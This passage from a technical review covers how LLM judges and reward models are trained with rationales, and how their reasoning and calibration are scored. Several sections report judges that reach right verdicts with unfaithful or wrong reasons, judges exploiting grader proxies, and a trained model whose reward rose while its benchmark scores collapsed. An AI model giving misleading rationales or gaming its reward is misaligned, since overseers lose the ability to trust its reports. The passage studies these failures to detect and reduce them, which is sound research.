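| Training | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no rationale | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| Bradley–Terry, with rationales by the untrained model | 69.1% | 59.6% | 78.1% |
| GRPO, comparing two answers | 63.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| GRPO, scoring each answer separately | 55.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
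| BTPO without the misalignment weight | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |
| BTPO | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |

The GRPO judges had no supervised warm-up. Some scored below 50%, which Feng and colleagues rounded up to 50% and attribute mostly to formatting errors. BTPO avoids such errors because it reads the probability of "Yes" directly. But formatting errors can't explain the whole gap. Feng and colleagues also tested RM-R1, a published 7-billion-parameter judge trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning, and it scored only 55.9% in mathematics after more fine-tuning on their data.

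The ordinary Bradley–Terry model is a more demanding baseline. BTPO beat it in all twelve combinations of four base models and three tasks, by margins of 1.3 to 9.1 points. Many of the smaller margins are within the sampling error of a single test, and the paper prints two different sets of BTPO scores for Qwen2.5-7B, but the lead is consistent enough to be hard to dismiss. The second row of the table also shows that adding rationales alone did little, and most of the benefit came from training the judge to write better ones.

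### Filtering once or sampling throughout

Filtered SFT is much simpler than reinforcement learning, and its first step follows the marginal gradient for each question. But Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *STEPWISER* that filtered SFT stalled. Their judge reads a mathematics solution one chunk at a time, writes an analysis of the newest chunk and ends with "Positive" or "Negative".

No person wrote or labelled anything for this judge. To label a chunk, a model completed the solution 16 times from just before the chunk and 16 times from just after it. In the main ablation, a chunk counted as good if the success rate from after it was more than 0.8 times the rate from before it.

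The researchers then compared several ways to train on these labels, using the ProcessBench score for finding the first wrong step.

| Training | Judge writes reasoning | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on labels | No | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| SFT on filtered rationales | Yes | 23.1 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Filtered SFT did slightly worse than training on the bare labels. Its training loss levelled off early, which Xiong and colleagues take as a sign that a model can't learn this kind of judging from a fixed data set. The loss curve is weak evidence for this, because a judge learning from its own text can already predict most of it, and the verdict contributes very little to the total loss. The benchmark score is stronger evidence. Stale rationales and the lack of negative examples are both plausible causes.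 The filter discards failures that reinforcement learning would use to make bad rationales less likely.

Reinforcement learning without reasoning produced most of the smaller model's gain. Reasoning added only 1.9 points for that model, compared with 12.6 for the larger one. A model may need to be fairly capable before it writes enough good rationales for reinforcement learning to select from.

Reinforcement learning on binary verdicts can fail when the labels are unbalanced. One labelling rule marked 70.2% of the chunks as good, so a judge could earn most of the reward by approving everything. Xiong and colleagues discarded examples until the labels were balanced. Leaving even a mild imbalance, with 56.5% of the labels positive, lowered the 7-billion-parameter judge's score from 60.5 to 47.9.

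The larger judge also tended to give the same verdict in all four attempts. GRPO learns from differences in reward within the group, so four equal rewards give no gradient, and early runs stopped improving after about 200 steps. To keep the attempts varied, the researchers let each update raise token probabilities further than it could lower them. Using the probability of the correct verdict as the reward, as the marginal gradient does, should also help, because two rationales that lead to the same verdict can still give it different probabilities, such as 0.95 and 0.85.

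In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem with preference pairs. They started with 707 carefully chosen examples that included rationales by DeepSeek-R1, then added a larger set of pairs with only labels. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 76.5% on RewardBench after SFT on the 707 examples alone. Adding filtered rationales for the other pairs lowered the score to 72.2% with one data set and 74.8% with another, while Think-J reached 81.1% and 84.1% with the same two sets.

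Think-J has two versions, and these figures are for whichever did better. One uses online reinforcement learning. The other trains offline on pairs of right and wrong rationales, with a combination of SFT and DPO. A second model fills in the missing rationale in each pair, given the two answers and the verdict to be justified. Testing the offline version with and without the wrong rationales would help show whether filtered SFT stalls because it lacks negative examples.

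### Self-training with a model that explains labels

A model that explains given verdicts can also supply rationales for SFT on a much larger scale. For GRAM-R², Wang and colleagues first trained such a model, which they call a preference-proving model, on comparisons with human-written rationales. It reads two answers and a preference label and writes a justification. It needs relatively few annotated examples because it only has to explain preferences, not predict them.

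For each labelled pair, the preference-proving model writes several justifications, and the researchers keep the one with the highest value of

$$-\frac{\log \pi(z \mid x, v)}{\log \pi(z)}$$

where $\pi$ is the preference-proving model and $v$ the label. The score penalises generic text. If a justification has a log-probability of −100 with the two answers and the label in view and −200 without them, it scores −0.5. A stock phrase that would fit almost any comparison might have log-probabilities of −100 and −110, for a score of −0.91.

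In this way, the researchers added rationales to the million labelled pairs that lacked them, then trained the first version of the judge on those pairs with plain SFT. Three rounds of self-training followed, each with 500,000 new unlabelled pairs of answers. In each round, the researchers took a majority vote over several of the judge's predictions to label the pairs, and the preference-proving model wrote rationales for the labels. They dropped uncertain labels and malformed rationales, then retrained the judge on the enlarged data set. Finally, they fine-tuned it on the human-annotated comparisons.

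The next table compares GRAM-R² with two reward models trained on the same labelled preference data. All three are based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle differences between answers, and JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative reward model | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| Generative judge | 79.2% | 76.9% |
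| GRAM-R² | 85.7% | 81.0% |

On RM-Bench, the gain over the generative judge was 8.7 points in mathematics and 8.1 in code, but only 1.2 in chat. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rationales and how much from the 1.5 million unlabelled pairs. In a test with different amounts of data, accuracy rose most over the first 1.5 million examples and more slowly after that.

GRAM-R² seems to contradict the evidence against training on another model's rationales, because its Llama model learned from rationales written by a Qwen model. The upper bound on the marginal loss may explain this result. SFT can move the judge's posterior towards the fixed annotations, which shrinks the KL divergence. A million varied examples may do this for far more kinds of question than the 61,000 pairs that Mahan and colleagues used.

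Self-training can also spread label errors, because the preference-proving model justifies whatever label it receives. Majority voting keeps the errors that the judge makes consistently, and the next round trains the judge on arguments for them. Developers should test the judge after each round on a fixed set of human-labeled examples and stop when its accuracy no longer improves.

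## Generalisation, and whether the reasoning explains the verdict

A judge's verdict can be right when its reasoning is wrong, and vice versa. Putting most of the training weight on the verdict rewards correct decisions but does little to constrain the rationale, because many different rationales can precede the same "A" or "B". Putting most of the weight on the rationale keeps the text close to the training examples, but the judge may learn to imitate their style without learning to judge correctly.

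Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone gives no weight to the quality of the reasoning. Two judges that are equally likely to be right on every question get the same reward on average, even if one checks the arithmetic in its reasoning and the other praises the layout.

### Readable, sound and faithful rationales

A rationale is readable if a person can follow it. It is sound if its statements about the answers are true and justify the verdict. It is faithful if the verdict depends on it, so a rationale with a different conclusion would have led to a different verdict.

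In Carol's problem, "Answer B is clearer and better organised" is readable but doesn't address the arithmetic. The sentence about dividing minutes by hours is sound, but it would be unfaithful if it came from a judge that always favours the second answer. A judge that adds up the hours wrongly and rejects a correct answer because of its own sum gives a faithful but unsound rationale.

A judge can assign high likelihood to reference rationales without its own reasoning being sound or faithful. If it matches the references perfectly, it repeats any false statements in them. Even with flawless references, writing "the total is wrong" instead of "the total is right" counts as only one wrong token.

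Faithfulness is even harder to get from likelihood, because the judge predicts the verdict from both the answers and the rationale. One judge might base its verdict on the rationale, while another ignores it and uses only the answers. If both are right on every training example with the same confidence, they have the same verdict loss. Their verdicts would differ only when the rationale and the answers support different verdicts, and a label filter removes most of those examples.

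### An early case for rationales

Ye, Li and colleagues argued in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (October 2024) that learning to write rationales makes a judge more robust. Their judge, Con-J, starts from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and writes eight judgments of each pair of answers, which the researchers sort into right and wrong using the preference label. Since all eight may favour the same answer, they also give the model a hint about which answer is better and ask for a judgment that matches it, once with a correct hint and once with a false one.

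Con-J then trains on pairs of right and wrong judgments with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + 10^{-6}\, L_{\text{SFT}}$$

For a rationale with a summed loss of 150 nats, the SFT term adds only 0.00015, while the DPO loss starts at 0.69. The table shows accuracy on three commercial data sets.

| Judge | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
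| SFT on right judgments only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Discriminative reward model | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Plain SFT on the judge's own correct judgments had almost no effect, as Mahan and colleagues also found. Con-J's lead over the discriminative model is statistically significant only in creative writing.

To test robustness, Ye and colleagues planted a misleading cue in some of the mathematics training pairs. In one version, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answer in a wordier style and the wrong answer in a more formal one. In the other, it padded the correct answer with a restatement of itself. The adversarial test reversed the cue, giving the wrong answer the wordier style or the padding. Con-J was more robust than the discriminative model. It also outperformed a version of itself without rationales when more than 20% of the training pairs contained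 the style cue, or more than 33% contained the padding cue.

Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the bias in the labels is divided between the verdict and the rationale, and that the rationale is less affected. That is plausible, but rationales that have the same bias also pass the label filter. The version trained without rationales also wrote none during the test, so the experiment can't show whether the protection came from learning to write rationales or from writing them at test time.

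Ye and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate the rationales from five checkpoints, trained on 2,000 to 50,000 pairs of judgments. As training went on, the rationales became more correct but agreed less with the verdicts that followed them. In one example, soldiers have to build a 2,000-metre line in five days and have averaged 350 metres a day for the first three, so they need to average 475 metres a day for the last two. Con-J correctly picks the answer that gives 475, but its rationale describes the other answer, which gives 700, as "straightforward and accurate", which would mislead anyone who relied on it.

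### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two studies from February 2026 measured how common this is. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. They took comparisons from HelpSteer3, which includes written human rationales, and had GPT-5 break each rationale into three to seven separate points. The judge listed its own reasons, and another language model matched them to the human points, using each reason at most once. Their metric, rationale consistency, is the average share of human points matched by the judge's reasons.

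One prompt is for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second answer because the first leaves out the game's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, but they noted that the second omits the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the second answer. o3 identified three of the experts' four points. o3-mini identified none, and praised the second answer for its claim that the slogans were under 100 characters, without counting the characters.

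The best of 19 models reached a consistency of only about 0.4, and o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their accuracy was similar. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model conceals its aims. Their evidence shows mismatched reasons but not concealment.

Consistency is better for comparing judges than for estimating how often a right verdict rests on a bad reason. A consistency of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the judge's reasons are wrong, because a true and relevant reason adds nothing to the score if the human experts didn't mention it. A judge limited to five reasons also can't score above 5/7, or 0.71, when the experts made seven points.

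*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that rate directly. Gemini-3-Pro writes a reference rationale for each comparison, using expert comments where they exist and the label alone where they don't. It then checks whether a judge's rationale contains the decisive reason in the reference. The paper calls the share of right verdicts that fail this check "spurious correctness". On HelpSteer3 it was 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning, 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for RRM-32B, a model trained specifically as a judge.

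Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, and it also wrote the references and did the grading. People checked the grader on only 53 cases, where its F1 against their decisions was 0.90.

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B have nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.1% and 74.7%. Lai and colleagues used each as the reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model kept improving with Qwen3-14B, while its benchmark scores collapsed with RRM-32B.

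### Rewarding the reasons

Both studies then trained judges by reinforcement learning with a reward that requires good reasons as well as a correct verdict. In the rationale-consistency study the reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{matches}} \text{precision at } k$$

$|H|$ is the number of human points, and the precision at $k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match one. The reward is zero if the verdict is wrong. Suppose the verdict is right, there are four human points, and the judge lists three reasons, of which the first and third match. The precisions at those two positions are 1 and 2/3, so the reward is 1.67/4, or 0.42. If the second and third match instead, the reward drops to 0.29, which encourages the judge to put the important reasons first.

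When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasoning, it began to give verdicts that contradicted that reasoning. When they multiplied the reasoning reward by the verdict reward, the judge beat others trained the same way on the verdict alone.

| Judge and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
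| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Training on the verdict alone made the reasons worse. Consistency on HelpSteer3 fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praise one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the product reward, consistency rose to 0.37. This improvement transferred poorly to creative writing, a subject with different annotators, where the product reward raised consistency from 0.24 to 0.25 and verdict-only training lowered it to 0.17.

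The choice of judge also affected the language models trained with it as a reward model. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a model trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%, and one trained with the other judge scored 69.1%. On the hard prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping error margins.

R-Align uses a stricter reward, which is 1 if the verdict is right and a grader accepts the reasons, and 0 otherwise. The table gives results on HelpSteer3. Its last column gives the average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter language model after training with each judge. That model scored 53.9 before training.

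| Judge and training | Accuracy | Right verdicts with rejected reasons | Score of the model trained with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, none | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Verdict-only training raised both accuracy and the share of bad reasons in the 14-billion-parameter (14B) judge, but changed neither much in the 8B judge on this benchmark. On RewardBench 2, the 14B judge trained with R-Align was 3.9 points more accurate than the one trained on verdicts alone, but on PPE-Preference R-Align gave no gain over verdict-only training at either size. The language model trained with the 8B R-Align judge also got worse at following precise instructions, and its IFBench score fell from 32.0 before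 training to 26.9.

Lai and colleagues report that a judge's accuracy hardly predicts how well the language model trained with it performs, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 on the three benchmarks. They find that the share of cases where both the verdict and the reasons are right predicts performance closely, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. These figures depend heavily on RRM-32B. For the six judges in the table, the published numbers give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still predicts performance better, but six judges from one model family are too few to say by how much.

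### Checking a rationale without a reference

A rationale can differ from the reference and still be right. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (October 2026) proposed scoring the rationale without a reference. Their method, DeCert, treats the rationale as a certificate for the verdict and gives it three scores between 0 and 1.

The soundness score is high if the evidence supports the rationale's claims and its conclusions follow from those claims. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it rests on. To score coverage, a language model lists up to six important differences between the answers without seeing the rationale. The score depends on how many of these differences the rationale addresses.

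The third score, decision support, measures whether the stated comparisons are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $\omega_k$, and the weights sum to 1. If the rationale establishes a result $d_k$ for some criteria (1 if A is better, −1 if B is better) and leaves the others open, the margin is

$$B = v \sum_{\text{settled}} \omega_k d_k - \sum_{\text{open}} \omega_k$$

where $v$ is 1 for the verdict "A" and −1 for "B", and the score is $(1+B)/2$. For code, correctness has a weight of 0.40, instruction following 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. A rationale that shows only that A is more correct gives a margin of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, because B could still win on everything else. If it also shows that A follows the instructions better, the margin rises to 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

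The overall quality is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a zero in any of them makes it zero. Sun and colleagues collect eight judgments of each comparison, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They train the judge with SFT on the best judgments and then with DPO on about 8,000 pairs. In about 3,000 of these pairs, both judgments have the right verdict and differ only in the quality of their reasons.

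One such pair concerns how long light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres. Answer A gives the correct 6.62 hours, and Answer B gives about five minutes because of a conversion error. Both judgments choose A. One identifies the conversion error and scores 0.98. The other calls five minutes "factually correct", prefers A for its presentation, and scores 0.49. A loss on verdicts alone would treat the two judgments as equally good.

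DeCert's judges were more accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks than judges trained on the same source data with verdicts alone. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 73.5% to 76.2% for Qwen3-8B. On JudgeBench, where a judge had to be right with the answers in both orders and random guessing would give 25%, it rose from 39.1% to 42.6% for Llama and from 48.3% to 52.0% for Qwen. Some of the gain may come from additional training pairs, since DeCert can learn from two judgments that are both right and verdict-only training cannot.

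DeCert also reduced the share of reasons that don't follow from their premises, from 21.5% to 3.3%, though a quarter of its reasons were still assertions that one answer was more correct, with no evidence cited. Sun and colleagues don't report how often a right verdict had wrong reasons, and they didn't use their judge to train a language model.

### A small set of human critiques

EnGRICH, also from October 2026, tries to make a few human critiques go further. Li and colleagues train a separate critic on their 12,000 human critiques. It learns to list the key points that a good rationale about a given comparison should contain, and to mark each as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the three counts, the quality of a rationale is

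$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If the judge matches three points and omits two, $q$ is 6/8, or 0.75. If it gets one of those two wrong instead of omitting it, $q$ falls to 6/9, or 0.67, so a false statement lowers $q$ more than an omission. A judgment with the right verdict gets 1 plus a multiple of $q$, and one with the wrong verdict gets 0. When every attempt at a comparison fails, the judge is told which points it missed, but not the label, and tries again. The critic keeps learning on the 48,000 comparisons that have only labels, and developers can discard it after training.

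| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| SFT on the human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The figures are averages over seven benchmarks. Imitating human critiques lowered one model's accuracy and raised the other's, so even good references don't make SFT reliable. Rewarding rationale consistency did no better than rewarding the verdict alone. This seems to contradict the gains Wang and colleagues reported, but the method needs human-written reasons, so here it could use only the 12,000 comparisons with critiques, a fifth of the data used to train the verdict-only judge.

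For the larger model, GPT-5.5 rated the reasons behind 17.1% of EnGRICH's correct verdicts as unreliable, compared with 25.8% without the reward for key points. Language models trained with EnGRICH's judge also did better than those trained with the verdict-only judge on all three benchmarks Li and colleagues tried. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, training with the verdict-only judge lowered the language model's score from 84.8% to 83.7%, while training with EnGRICH's judge raised it to 87.1%.

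### Where the cost goes

In all four studies, accuracy and the quality of the reasons improved together, so a developer doesn't have to give up one for the other. The conflict between them arises because neither verdict labels nor token likelihood measures the quality of the reasons. Adding a signal that measures this quality makes the conflict much weaker, but someone has to supply that signal.

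| Method | Source of the standard | What applies it to the judge's rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency | Human reasons, split into points by GPT-5 | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| R-Align | References by Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
| DeCert | Issues listed by GPT-4o-mini | Language-model checks of each claim |
| EnGRICH | 12,000 human critiques, turned into key points by Qwen3.7-Max | A critic built on the same model as the judge |

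The studies disagree about whether people are still needed. Wang and colleagues argue that they are, because the best models find only about 40% of the points people raised. Lai and colleagues argue that in good preference data the decisive reason is objective enough for a strong model to write down, since the strongest models rarely fail the study's check. The two results are compatible, because finding one decisive reason is much easier than finding everything several experts noticed. The standard a judge needs depends on its use, since one decisive reason may be enough to pick the better of two solutions, but feedback to a writer should cover more.

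The grader is a new proxy that a judge can learn to exploit, and the published checks show weaknesses. On 500 human-annotated comparisons, the model that lists important issues for DeCert found only 29% of the issues in the reference lists. In a test of DeCert's scoring, the score dropped for 89.5% of rationales with fabricated evidence but for only 67.4% of those with key issues removed. When Sun and colleagues added only true but irrelevant details, the score still dropped for about a fifth of rationales.

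EnGRICH shows that grading a judge's reasoning against a poor standard can be worse than not grading it. When Li and colleagues stopped training the part of the critic that lists key points, the Gemma judge's average fell from 70.3% to 66.7%, slightly below that of the judge trained on verdicts alone.

Some of the gains may also come from copying a stronger model, since Gemini-3-Pro wrote R-Align's references. The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is a less likely source because it was a worse judge than the 14B model it helped train. Its verdict and reasons were both right in 47.4% of HelpSteer3 cases, compared with 54.0% for the 14B model. It could still serve as the grader because comparing a rationale with a reference is easier than writing a good one.

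### Testing faithfulness

None of these rewards requires the verdict to depend on the rationale. A judge could decide from the answers, then write sound reasons for that decision, and still earn the full reward.

Sun and colleagues edited one of the answers slightly to change an important strength or fault, then checked whether the rationale changed too. With DeCert, Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment in 88.9% of 1,000 edited cases, compared with 64.5% before training. This shows that the rationale depends on the answers, which is necessary for soundness, but not that the verdict depends on the rationale. Sun and colleagues say their analyses don't establish faithfulness.

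When Ye and colleagues gave Con-J's rationales to the untrained model, its verdicts became more accurate, by about as much as with GPT-4o's rationales. Con-J's rationales therefore contain useful information, but this result does not show whether Con-J itself uses that information.

A direct test keeps the question and answers fixed, replaces the rationale $z$ with another text $z'$, and compares $p_\theta(v \mid x, z)$ with $p_\theta(v \mid x, z')$. None of the four 2026 studies reports this test on its judge, but it takes only a forward pass per example. Suppose a judge gives "B" a probability of 0.97 after its own rationale. The developer can then try several replacements:

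- A rationale that argues for A. If the probability of "B" stays at 0.94, the verdict hardly depends on the text.
- A paraphrase with the same content. The probability should barely move, and a large change means that the judge responds to wording.
- The same rationale with only the decisive sentence reversed. This shows whether the verdict depends on the stated reason or on the general tone.
- No rationale, or only its first sentence. If "B" already has a probability of 0.95, the judge had probably settled on its verdict before it wrote its reasons.

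The last test is needed because a judge can pass the first three even if it chose a response before writing its reasoning. It might choose B because of its position, write an argument for B, and then base the verdict on that argument. The text would determine the verdict, but the stated reason would not explain why the judge chose B.

A very large effect in the first test is not ideal either, because a judge that follows any rationale will also follow its own mistaken ones. The second stage of TRACT probably helped to prevent this. Ideally, the verdict changes when the new rationale is sound and stays the same when the rationale makes a claim that the answers plainly contradict. Testing this requires pairs of answers with human-written rationales of both kinds.

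### Judges that show no text

A judge that writes no rationale can't give misleading reasons, and it may generalise well. On the unmodified test sets, Con-J was about as accurate without rationales as with them, even after training on biased data. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers in their data already contain the reasoning, so a judge gains little by writing it out. The image-editing judge from *Joint Reward Modeling* learned from explanations without having to write them.

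Published discriminative models look weaker than judges that write rationales on some subjects but not others. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model without rationales scored 95.7% on the safety part of RM-Bench, above the 93.6% of their best judge, but only 54.5% on code, where their judge reached 84.4%. The models differ in size and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the rationale. The 2026 studies compare their methods mainly with judges that also write rationales but are trained on verdicts alone. Beating those judges doesn't show that a judge trained on the same labels would do worse if it wrote no rationale.

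If the judge only supplies rewards and nobody reads its output, an unfaithful rationale does no harm in itself. The developer can test such a judge by changing the answers and watching the score, much as Xu and Gao did in their audit of failure attribution. Faithfulness matters when a person uses the rationale to decide whether to trust the verdict, because a convincing explanation that had no influence on the verdict can hide an error the person might have questioned if they had seen only the score.

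## Reading scores from the judge and testing it

A generative judge produces text, so the developer has to choose how to turn that text into a score. The method affects which answer wins a best-of-N selection and whether the score can serve as a probability. The developer can change the method without retraining the judge.

### Three ways to read a score

The simplest method scores the printed verdict as 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". All accepted answers then tie, so if a judge accepts nine of 16 candidates, the developer has to pick one of the nine at random.

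Reading the probability of "Yes" at the verdict position avoids most ties. If other tokens take some of the probability, the developer divides the probability of "Yes" by the sum for "Yes" and "No". When the judge reasons first, this score depends on the rationale it happened to write, so the third method averages over $K$ sampled rationales:

$$s_K(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, z_i)$$

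The average estimates the marginal likelihood of "Yes". Zhang and colleagues call it majority voting, although their formula averages probabilities instead of counting votes. In one of their examples, a solution to a competition problem contains an algebra error, and the average over 32 rationales is 0.438. They print only one of these rationales, which ends in "No" and doesn't show how close the decision was.

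In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested four judges, three general-purpose models and one fine-tuned for judging. They compared the verdict each judge printed with the probability-weighted average of its possible verdicts. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Using it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3% when the model rated answers from 1 to 9 without reasoning.

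Breaking ties accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. The printed scores tied on 35% of the pairs and got half credit for each tie, while the average picked the better answer in 69% of those pairs. The expected score in TRACT gave trained judges a similar advantage.

### When a vote and an average disagree

Suppose a judge writes five rationales about each of two answers and gives "Yes" these probabilities:

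| Answer | Five probabilities of "Yes" | Votes for "Yes" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.55, 0.55, 0.05, 0.05 | 3 of 5 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.95, 0.90, 0.45, 0.45, 0.40 | 2 of 5 | 0.63 |

A majority vote selects A, but averaging the probabilities selects B. The vote treats 0.55 and 0.95 as the same, and it is unstable near 0.5. If one probability moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the share of votes rises by a fifth, while the average rises by 0.004.

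Voting is still useful when a developer can see a model's text but not its probabilities. If the software samples each verdict instead of taking the more probable one, the expected share of votes equals the average probability, though sampling adds some noise. Voting and averaging also agree when every probability is close to 0 or 1.

The average can also flag verdicts to recheck. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model check 1,152 solution steps. They combined ten rationales per step and computed the entropy of the resulting verdict probabilities, which is highest when "Yes" and "No" are equally likely. A randomly chosen correct verdict had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Entropy is therefore good enough for choosing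 which verdicts to recheck first, but too weak a signal to justify trusting the rest unchecked.

### Why reasoning pushes the probability towards 0 or 1

Once a judge has written that the share in Carol's problem is "20%, not 12%", it is almost certain to give the verdict "No". Any uncertainty was in which rationale the judge would write, and a score based on a single rationale doesn't measure that uncertainty.

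Suppose a judge approves an answer in 70% of its rationales and rejects it in the rest. The probability of "Yes" is 0.99 after an approving rationale and 0.01 after a rejecting one. The average over many rationales is about 0.70, but no single rationale gives a score near that.

A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

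$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated from scores sorted into bins. It is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin.

A judge scores ten answers, five of which are correct. It gives 0.9 to five answers, four of them correct, and 0.2 to the other five, one of them correct. The gaps between the score and the fraction correct are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05. The Brier score is 0.165. A judge that scores all ten answers at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but it can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and its Brier score is worse, at 0.25.

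For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports ECE but never uses it to choose between methods. Some papers sum the squared error over both verdicts, which doubles the Brier score, so published values are not always comparable.

In the example where 70% of rationales approve the answer, suppose the answer has a 70% chance of being correct whichever rationale the judge writes. The expected Brier score is then 0.41 for a single rationale and 0.21 for the average. Real rationales often contain useful evidence, which lowers the Brier score for a single rationale, but averaging keeps that evidence too.

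### Calibration with and without reasoning

Wang and colleagues measured how much reasoning narrows the spread of a judge's verdict probabilities. When GPT-4o chose between two answers on RewardBench, their average standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. When the judge gave scores and the developer averaged over the score tokens, leaving out the reasoning also improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. But when Llama-3.1-8B had to name the better of two answers, its accuracy was 74.2% with reasoning and 68.6% without. Each judgment used one rationale, so these results don't show how much averaging over several would recover.

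*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect poorly calibrated verdicts from a judge that reasons first. Cross-entropy training tends to calibrate a language model that can predict, before its first token, how likely it is to reach each answer. A model that has yet to reason may be unable to predict this. The theory covers only cross-entropy training, so it gives no reason to expect calibrated verdicts after reinforcement learning.

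The most detailed measurements come from a company's report on its own models. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models that assign a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question, such as whether an answer is correct. Their AutoThink models first give probabilities without reasoning. If no option reaches 0.9, the model writes up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and gives new probabilities. The final answer combines the two sets, weighting the new one 75% and the old one 25%.

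The table shows calibration error in percentage points on 2,986 held-out questions. The last column gives results for the default procedure, in which the judge skips the reasoning on questions where its confidence is high.

| Model | After reasoning | After reasoning, with temperature scaling | Default procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 8.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 9B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 27B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

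Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant fitted on labelled examples. With a constant of 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91. If the developer averages the judge's probabilities over several rationales, scaling each one before averaging can change how the answers rank, so it is safer to calibrate the average.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried to fix calibration during training by rewarding reasoning for improving a score similar to the Brier score, instead of only for leading to the right option. This lowered the 4B model's calibration error after reasoning from 9.0 to 8.1 points. Temperature scaling, which fits only one constant, lowered it much more, to 3.1 points before this training and 3.2 after it.

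Reasoning does not always harm calibration. On DecisionPivot, a benchmark of questions that often require calculation, the 4B AutoThink model had a calibration error of 2.4 points, while the company's 4B model without reasoning had 7.3. At 27B, the two had about the same error. The models also differ in training and attention, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap at 4B. A judge that can't do a calculation in one pass may still be confident about the result, and reasoning can correct that.

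Selecting the best answer also distorts calibration. Of the individual answers that the 9B model scored between 0.8 and 0.9, 92% were correct. Of the answers in that range that scored highest among 32, only 78% were correct, because taking the maximum favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. A developer who wants to report the probability that the selected answer is correct should therefore calibrate on selected answers.

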